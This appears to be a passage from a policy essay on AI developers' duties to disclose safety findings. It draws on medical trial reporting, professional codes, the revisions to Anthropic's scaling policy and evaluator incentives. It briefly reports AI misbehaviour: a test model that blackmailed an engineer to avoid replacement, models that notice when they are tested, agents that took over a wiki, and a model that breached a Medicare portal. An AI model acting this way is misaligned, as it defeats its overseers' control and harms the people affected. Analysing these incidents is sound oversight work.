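Companies that want to sell a drug in the US must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of their trials, including those they never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 studies and 12,564 patients, with the medical literature.

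| FDA's judgement | Studies | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the published papers, 94% of the trials appeared positive (48 of 51), but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive (38 of 74). The published papers also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had failed to submit the unfavourable studies or journals had rejected them.

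Turner and colleagues found that 97% of the positive studies were published, against 39% of the others, and most of that 39% were presented as positive. This bias was worse than in the invented AI company described earlier, where reviewers approved 95% of favourable studies and 60% of unfavourable ones. The researchers could measure it only because a government agency held the complete record. No agency holds such a record of AI developers' safety tests, so nobody can repeat the study for AI.

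Congress turned part of the medical duty into law in 2007. For most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, the sponsor or lead researcher must post summary results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing the main measurements. The law allows delays in some cases, such as when the FDA has not yet approved the product. The FDA can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day, and federal funders can withhold grants.

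*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 40.9% had reported on time, and 63.8% had reported at all. The FDA had not fined anyone. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so a wish to protect sales cannot explain most of the failures. Large companies have staff to file these reports, while a university researcher may have moved on to the next project.

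These figures are poor, but much better than anything available about AI developers. DeVito's team knew how many results were missing because sponsors must register trials in advance. An AI developer could register each major safety evaluation before running it, with the model's name hidden if necessary. Outsiders would then know that a result existed even if the company never published it.

### The codes and the developers' rules together

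The table compares the codes with some of the developers' rules covered in earlier sections.

| Rule | What a person or company must say | What they may say | To whom | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE code | That their judgement was overruled and life or property is in danger | Informed technical opinions | Danger: employer or client and an appropriate authority. Opinions: the public | NSPE, if they are a member; a state licensing board, if its own rules match |
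| ACM code | Signs of risks that might cause harm | Possibly more, if leaders do not act | Leaders first, then appropriate authorities for confidential evidence | ACM, up to expulsion |
| IEEE code | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | Explanations of what new technology can do, which IEEE encourages | Not specified for dangers | IEEE, up to expulsion |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Results of research on people, including negative ones | Anything else that participants' privacy allows | The public | Employers, ethics committees and medical regulators, under their own rules |
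| Medical journals' rules | Funding and conflicts of interest | Their results, without a sponsor's veto | The journal's readers | The journal, by rejecting the paper |
| US trial-reporting law | Summary results, usually within a year | A fuller account | The public | The FDA, by fines; federal funders, by withholding grants |
| OpenAI's policy for staff | Nothing to the public | Good-faith concerns about misconduct or safety | Managers, the compliance team, a hotline or a public authority | OpenAI, up to dismissal |
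| OpenAI's approval clause for evaluators | Nothing to the public | Results that OpenAI has approved in writing | The public | OpenAI, in court or by ending access |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | No announced duty to publish | Assessments of risk, less the redactions Anthropic requires | The public | Anthropic, in court or by ending access |

Only the medical rules clearly oblige anyone to make findings public. Under the engineering and computing codes, warnings mostly go to people who can act on them. That is reasonable when a competent authority exists, such as an inspector with the power to close a bridge that worries an engineer. A duty to notify an authority is worth less in AI, where the authorities are still learning the subject. An AI researcher in California can call the attorney general, who may have nobody on staff able to judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

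### The "Right to Warn" principles

The current and former employees who wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
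3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, employees would remain free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. The signatories accepted that employees should use that process first once it exists, and that they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

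All four principles permit researchers to speak out but don't require them to, so they cover De George's first three conditions and omit the last two. This was probably wise, because the signatories were asking companies for protection, and a duty to speak would have exposed their colleagues to punishment from both sides. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee among the thirteen to sign by name. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

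Developers have since moved closest to the first principle. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their standard non-disparagement clauses, and Google promised not to enforce its clause against people who leave. But the principle's ban on retaliation covers only vested benefits. A company could comply with that wording and still dismiss a critic whose remaining shares had not vested, though this would be hard to reconcile with the third principle.

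OpenAI told Axios in response to the letter that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. These cover part of the second principle, but they do not give staff an anonymous route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Such a route would matter most to an employee whose concern the board had already dismissed.

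OpenAI's current policy also conflicts with the fourth principle, because it lists media leaks as misconduct and makes no exception for when internal channels have failed. Companies can understandably object that the signatories did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so an employee who lost an argument could declare the process a failure and publish a trade secret. An independent organisation could settle the question by confirming that an employee had raised a serious concern and received no adequate answer. The employee could then describe the danger publicly, leaving out the technical secrets.

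### A proposed code for alignment research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a code that covers how researchers support their claims as well as what they disclose. Researchers would register their plans in advance and release code, data and models. They would report failures along with successes, disclose conflicts of interest, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. For a major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They would also preserve data, conduct routine adversarial review and keep a register of uncertainties. The eighth principle is called "epistemic hygiene" in one list and "decision relevance" in the scoring guide, and the two have different requirements.

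The requirements increase with the importance of the claim. An exploratory paper would need little more than clear labels on its speculation and a short list of uncertainties, while a paper used to justify releasing a model would have to follow the whole code.

Researchers could still withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material. Navaie's "disclosure ladder" has four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they synthesise the drug.

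Each restriction would need approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study and an external expert. For less important claims that involve proprietary knowledge, a company's own safety team could replace the external expert. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the committee's members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a second committee with at least half new members would review the challenge.

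This is clearly better than the reviews described earlier, in which Google would not tell Timnit Gebru who had objected to her paper. But the committee's questions concern misuse, so they suit information hazards much better than trade secrets. A company that wanted to keep a training method from rivals would either fail the committee's test or have to present a commercial concern as a public danger. The separate commercial review suggested earlier would remove the temptation to misrepresent the concern.

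Navaie's evidence that researchers need the code is suggestive but limited. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its main claim (95% confidence interval 0% to 27.8%). Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Navaie scored all the papers alone, and a larger study with two scorers is under way.

A second exercise scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight got zero for full reporting, which covers negative results, conflicts of interest and corrections. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group, but the published averages range from 0 to 1 because the scoring guide gives partial credit for strong in-house checks. Navaie chose the papers for variety, and they date from 2017 to 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of current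 practice.

Navaie recognises that a company adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoid. The proposal therefore relies on conferences to require compliance for important safety claims, funders to spend perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent results, and regulators to write similar rules into their standards. Random audits would discourage authors from only appearing to comply. These measures could work well for academics, who need to publish at conferences. But conferences can't enforce the code when a developer publishes a report on its own website or decides not to write one.

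### Does a code need a licence behind it?

A professional code for AI researchers could seem to have little force. Researchers need no licence, so nobody can bar them from working if they break the code, and a developer can dismiss them for obeying it.

Licensing matters less in engineering than this objection assumes. State boards, not NSPE, issue licences, and many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. A penalty also achieves little if nobody applies it. In DeVito's figures, for example, most trials missed a legal deadline backed by daily fines.

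Journals changed researchers' behaviour without controlling anyone's licence. From 2005, the medical editors refused to publish new trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% around the deadline, from 13,153 in May of that year to 22,714 in October. The editors succeeded because researchers needed publication, which only the editors could provide. Outside evaluators might have similar power if regulators, insurers or large customers refused to rely on safety claims unless an independent evaluator had been free to check them.

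A code can also give a researcher grounds to refuse an order. A manager who asks a researcher to remove a failed test from a report can dismiss a personal objection as stubbornness, but will find it harder to dismiss one based on a rule that the whole field accepts, especially if the company has endorsed it. The researcher can refuse without leaking anything, and so without breaching confidentiality.

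Whether a refusal stops anything depends on how many other people could do the job. Suppose a company needs one qualified person to sign a safety report, and each qualified person refuses independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each person refuses | Nobody signs, if two are qualified | Nobody signs, if ten are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |

A widely shared code could therefore make a difference in a small specialist team, but a company with many qualified staff would probably find someone willing to do what the code forbids. In practice, staff members' decisions are not independent, since a refusal may embolden colleagues and a dismissal may frighten them.

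American courts have given some legal weight to refusals based on professional codes. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor refused to work on a drug for infants because it contained saccharin, which she feared was harmful. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that employees can sue if their dismissal violates a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code may sometimes express one. The doctor lost because the court found no such mandate in the Hippocratic oath she relied on. In *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), Colorado's Supreme Court let a dismissed accountant base her claim on the rules of her state licensing board.

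A vague promise to benefit humanity would probably fare no better in court than the Hippocratic oath. A specific rule, such as a ban on signing a safety report that omits a known failed test, would have a better chance, but a judge might treat it as a private group's opinion if no state board backed it. Developers could solve that problem by writing the rule into their employment contracts and promising not to punish anyone for following it. A researcher fired for refusing to sign such a report could then sue for breach of contract without having to persuade a court that the code expresses public policy.

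## Why do the duties weaken over time?

Developers share less of their general research than they did in 2018, when OpenAI still released most of its work. But they have taken on more duties to report test results and incidents, and some have dropped rules that kept staff quiet. The table gives the direction of each change and the quality of the evidence for it.

| Duty | Change since 2018 | Evidence |
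|---|---|---|
| To publish research | Weaker: OpenAI withholds model designs, and DeepMind has embargoed some papers | Good for OpenAI, whose own reports show it; largely anonymous accounts for DeepMind |
| To publish test results for new models | Stricter: a custom that California turned into law | Good: public documents and a statute |
| To report incidents | Stricter: new laws, and OpenAI's voluntary rules | Good |
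| To submit papers for review | Stricter at Google and Meta, and probably at OpenAI | Leaked documents for Google in 2020; mostly anecdotal otherwise |
| Not to criticise the company | Weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and partly at Google since 2026 | Good: contracts and company statements |
| To keep secrets | Much the same on paper, perhaps stricter in practice | Anecdotal |
| To get a developer's approval for an outside report | Weaker for METR, but still in force for some other evaluators | Good for METR, patchy for the rest |

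Of the duties to publish or disclose, only the voluntary duty to publish research has clearly weakened, and the stricter reviews are largely how authors experience that change. Five mechanisms could explain it, and some also explain why companies retreat from other safety promises. Nobody has tested them properly, because only the companies have records of what they decided and why.

### Research gains commercial value

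In 2018 few customers paid for language models, so a developer lost little by explaining how it had built one. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, a technique that raised revenue by 1% would add about $670 million a year.

OpenAI is the clearest case. It cited only the danger of misuse when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but it also cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's design in 2023. Danger could still explain part of the change, because the models had become much more capable. But danger can't explain restrictions on embarrassing but harmless results. DeepMind's scientists said the company had held back work in which Google's models compared poorly with others. That evidence favours the commercial explanation, but it comes from anonymous staff at one company.

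The effect on safety findings is less clear. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page report on Claude Opus 4, including a fictional test where the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A Fortune newsletter, reposted as Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, raised the concern that the backlash against Anthropic would lead other companies to disclose less. It noted that Google had published a thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no system card. But both lapses came before the backlash, so they can't have been a reaction to it.

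Anthropic's 2026 securities filing gives some idea of how a developer describes these risks to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors. The warnings that journalists quoted mostly concern dangerous models, safety incidents and political hostility rather than the publication of safety findings. The closest to that subject is a warning that Anthropic's public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned of a backlash if it failed to take a position.

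*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in an earlier draft of the filing, called the returns on its safety spending unclear but wrote that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. The draft also disclosed that Anthropic's models may notice when it is testing them. Selling shares to the public can increase disclosure because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk. But investors need to know about dangers to the company, which are not always the same as dangers to everyone else.

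### Vague words stretch

A company can tighten a rule without changing its wording. Google's review of "sensitive" topics extended to the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. DeepMind's embargo was for "strategic" papers, which could include almost any paper of interest to a competitor. Companies can also read a word narrowly when it creates a duty for them. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it was not a "frontier" model.

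The alternative explanation is that the words kept their meaning, but more papers touched on something commercially or legally sensitive as Google put AI into more products. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to submit similar papers several years apart and compare the reviewers' decisions. Without that comparison, the only evidence that the meaning was stretched is a handful of suggestive cases.

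Definitions help preserve a duty only if the developer leaves them unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to get an outside review of any risk report that covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where progress is much faster than it would be without AI, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue.

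That distinction is sensible, but it also narrows the conditions for an outside review. The other condition, that a report is significantly redacted, is harder for executives to avoid. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge that a report meets it. The trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review on its own initiative. It had not done so for the August 2026 report when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

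Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision better matched the threat it was worried about.

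### The company that made a promise can rewrite it

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example of rewriting, because the company keeps the old versions online. The first version, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping that promise would have required the company to decide what counted as too dangerous before it had a valuable model near that threshold.

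In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the evaluations for each next level in advance. It said dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, so the old approach added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than eight weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. By then Anthropic had defined some capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests it had promised in 2023.

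Readers could easily have missed the change. Anthropic (2026) called the March 2025 updates minor on its web page listing the versions, and mentioned the new promise there but not the abandoned one. A marked-up copy linked from the page did discuss the abandoned promise. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board must approve each revision after consulting the trust.

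The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic had previously described its central promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In the new version, it promised some measures regardless of what other companies do. It presented stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

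Anthropic added several disclosure duties at the same time. It must publish regular risk reports, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and report important departures from the safeguards it described before. It must also publish a safety roadmap and grade its own progress, although the roadmap's goals are not firm commitments. The table lists the main changes in each version.

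| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longer interval between full assessments, from three months of model improvements to six | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No need to define the next level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No unilateral pledge to hold back unsafe models | Risk reports and safety roadmaps |
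| April 2026 | | The trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | Higher threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees must see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction |

Anthropic has mostly loosened its promises about what it will do while tightening those about what it will reveal. This could be because it wants to avoid expensive constraints, since publishing a report costs much less than delaying a model. It could also be because Anthropic has learned from experience that it can't predict the right safeguards years ahead, but can usefully describe the ones it has.

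Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, made the second case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, reached a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. They added that the result would depend on how Anthropic applied the changes and how other companies reacted.

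In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, thezvi objected that many people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge, for instance, has no remedy now that it is gone. Karnofsky replied to the general complaint in remarks quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, so he thought it inaccurate to say that Anthropic could revise its promises at any time. He wanted people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

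The same discussion suggested an easy improvement. If revisions already take about a year, Anthropic could commit to a formal process that is no slower. At present it must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any notice. Six months' notice would let staff, customers and legislators object while the old promise was still in force.

A company can also rewrite a promise so that it depends on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy now has an appendix on competitors, which says the company will delay development if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it will delay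 until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

None of these duties applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most likely case and the one in which a pause would have the biggest downside. Anthropic can still choose to pause. If it goes ahead partly because rivals would create the danger regardless, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

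In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

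One careless developer could give the others grounds to relax. But Anthropic promised to publish its risk reports regardless of what competitors do, and OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment. Disclosure duties have survived the retreat from stronger promises partly because a developer can admit that its safeguards are weaker than it would like and still sell its model. If it stopped training for six months, it might lose customers to a rival.

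### The people who defended a norm leave

When people who care about these duties leave, fewer of their colleagues remember why a rule exists or are willing to argue for it. Google lost both leaders of its ethical AI team in the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper. Miles Brundage, who had helped with OpenAI's publication rules, left partly because the constraints had become too much for him. OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had worried that METR would get too little access.

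Staff departures may weaken the duties less than growth does. Suppose a company has 300 employees when it makes a promise, and 15% of them leave each year. After three years, 184 of them remain. If the company has grown to 5,300 employees, about Anthropic's size in September 2026, the original staff make up 3.5%. If none of them had left, they would still make up only 5.7%. A fast-growing company must therefore teach its norms to new employees, even if everyone who defended those norms stays.

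Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a company has often already weakened a norm by the time its defenders leave, and that is why they go, as Brundage's account suggests. The Anthropic rewrite doesn't fit this mechanism, since Karnofsky is a prominent advocate of AI safety who pushed for the change from inside. The evidence consists of individual stories. A better test would compare a company's decisions on similar papers before and after particular people left.

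### Evaluators depend on future access

An evaluator that publishes an unflattering claim informs the public and strengthens its own reputation for candour. But it may also annoy the developer and lose access that it needs for later work. If it cares about both, it will soften the claim when:

value of stating the claim < added chance of losing access × value of future access

Suppose, using invented numbers, that future access is worth 100 points to an evaluator and each unflattering claim adds a 10% chance of losing it. The expected loss is 10 points per claim, so the evaluator omits a minor embarrassment if reporting it is worth 6 points but reports a serious flaw if doing so is worth 40. This resembles METR's pilot with four developers, in which METR left out some unflattering claims. The table, also based on invented numbers, shows how the result changes under other arrangements.

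| Arrangement | Value of future access | Added chance of losing it | The evaluator softens claims worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits, which the developer can end | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Embedded evaluators, whom the developer can remove | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Embedded evaluators with a legal right of access | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| A compulsory audit by a firm that the developer chooses and pays | 500 | 10% | 50 |

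Better access can make an evaluator more timid because it has more to lose. In this example, embedding the evaluator triples the value of its access, so it would soften a claim worth 20 points that it would have published unchanged after an occasional visit. The embedded evaluator may still tell the public more overall, since it sees much more.

A legal right of access reduces the chance of loss in the model to 1%, rather than zero, because a hostile developer could still answer questions slowly or unhelpfully. At 1%, the evaluator would publish everything worth more than 3 points, including the minor embarrassment.

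A law that merely requires an audit may make auditors less candid, because they could lose their fees as well as their access if the developer hires someone gentler next time. Illinois has passed a requirement for independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and its effect on candour will depend partly on who can replace the auditor. Anthropic's outside-review rules address the problem by excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. However, Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval.

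The model leaves out some reasons to be candid. A developer that dropped METR after a critical report would look guilty, so the chance of losing access may be small. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's evidence did not support one of its claims about risk, and Anthropic gave METR broader access that autumn. METR may also have softened some claims simply because the evidence for them was poor, which is the reason it gave.

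Dependence on access better explains why a particular report is mild than why duties weaken over time. METR's terms improved between 2025 and 2026, from agreements that required a developer's approval to agreements that allowed only redactions. This explanation predicts a decline only if access becomes more valuable or easier to lose, and embedding could well make it more valuable.

### Exposure and staff pressure

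Companies have sometimes reversed course within days of bad publicity.

| What became public | What the company did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Within a week |
| The same agreements | Anthropic began removing its own non-disparagement clauses | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's silence about the wiki that its agents took over, September 2026 | OpenAI adopted rules for disclosing misbehaviour | About two weeks |
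| Google's lifetime ban on criticism, October 2026 | Google promised not to enforce it against people who leave | 9 days |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | Anthropic promised to revise part of it | Within days |

The speed makes coincidence unlikely, although this is less certain for Anthropic's clauses. The critical post *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports that Anthropic backed down only after OpenAI was criticized, whereas Anthropic attributed the change to its mission. Anthropic's scaling policy has since been changed to say that no non-disparagement clause may stop someone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This is a firmer concession than a reassuring email, but Anthropic can change that policy too.

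Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that pressure works because many employees want to do the right thing, and companies fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. This is plausible in a field where a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace. But Wiblin is campaigning for more of this pressure, and he gives examples without counting how often it has succeeded or failed.

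Exposure has often failed to reverse a developer's decision. Obsolete's report did not bring back the promise to define safety levels in advance, and criticism of the February 2026 rewrite did not restore the pledge to hold back unsafe models. OpenAI has not reinstated the three researchers it dismissed. Nearly 2,700 signatures at Google in 2020 and 2021 led to clearer rules but no independent appeal. Exposure seems to work best against a term that is simple to explain, embarrassing to defend and cheap to drop, such as a gag clause. It seems to work less well when the developer would have to keep an expensive promise, such as one to delay a valuable model.

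### Laws can hold a promise in place

Legislation doesn't depend on the public's attention. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a good argument for it in June 2025. He wrote that companies already disclosed how they tested their models, but their incentive to do so might change as the models became more powerful, so a law might be needed to make them continue (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Anthropic later supported California's SB 53.

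So far legislators have mostly turned existing practice into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did passed. Such laws do more to keep companies from backsliding than to make them disclose anything new, but they can also demand more, as New York's does by requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

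A company can limit how much of its own policy becomes binding. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* explains that the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its scaling policy voluntary. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic can now aim higher in the voluntary document without risking a fine for falling short, but California probably can't use the framework provision to enforce Anthropic's most ambitious promises.

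### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal AI bill among lawmakers. Much of the criticism was about how hard the bill would make it for the government to halt a dangerous model, but the bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would instead require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department.

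Wiblin wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would undo most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, called it weaker than existing state laws in some areas, including internal use and reporting deadlines. He also quoted Anthropic's June position that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in its proposal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought Anthropic deserved some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill. But thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes Bullock's warning that auditors who need no government licence would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audits.

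Anthropic confirmed the draft the day it became public. A spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a longer reply from that weekend by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that it left states free to pass whistleblower laws. He promised to clarify that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that Anthropic was considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

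Cimino defended common federal standards in areas such as public disclosure of tests and incident reporting, and he did not offer to let states keep their own disclosure rules. The critics are therefore right that the draft would stop states from requiring these disclosures, but Anthropic is also right that federal law would still require developers to make them.

For some incidents, the federal duty could be broader than California's. Cimino said that developers would have to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. That might have covered OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, which SB 53 probably did not cover. But states, which have created most of developers' current disclosure duties in the US, would lose the power to add requirements. If Congress wrote a weak rule or failed to update it, California could no longer fill the gap. A federal minimum that let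 states require more would avoid this, but developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, which supporters of a single national standard want to prevent.
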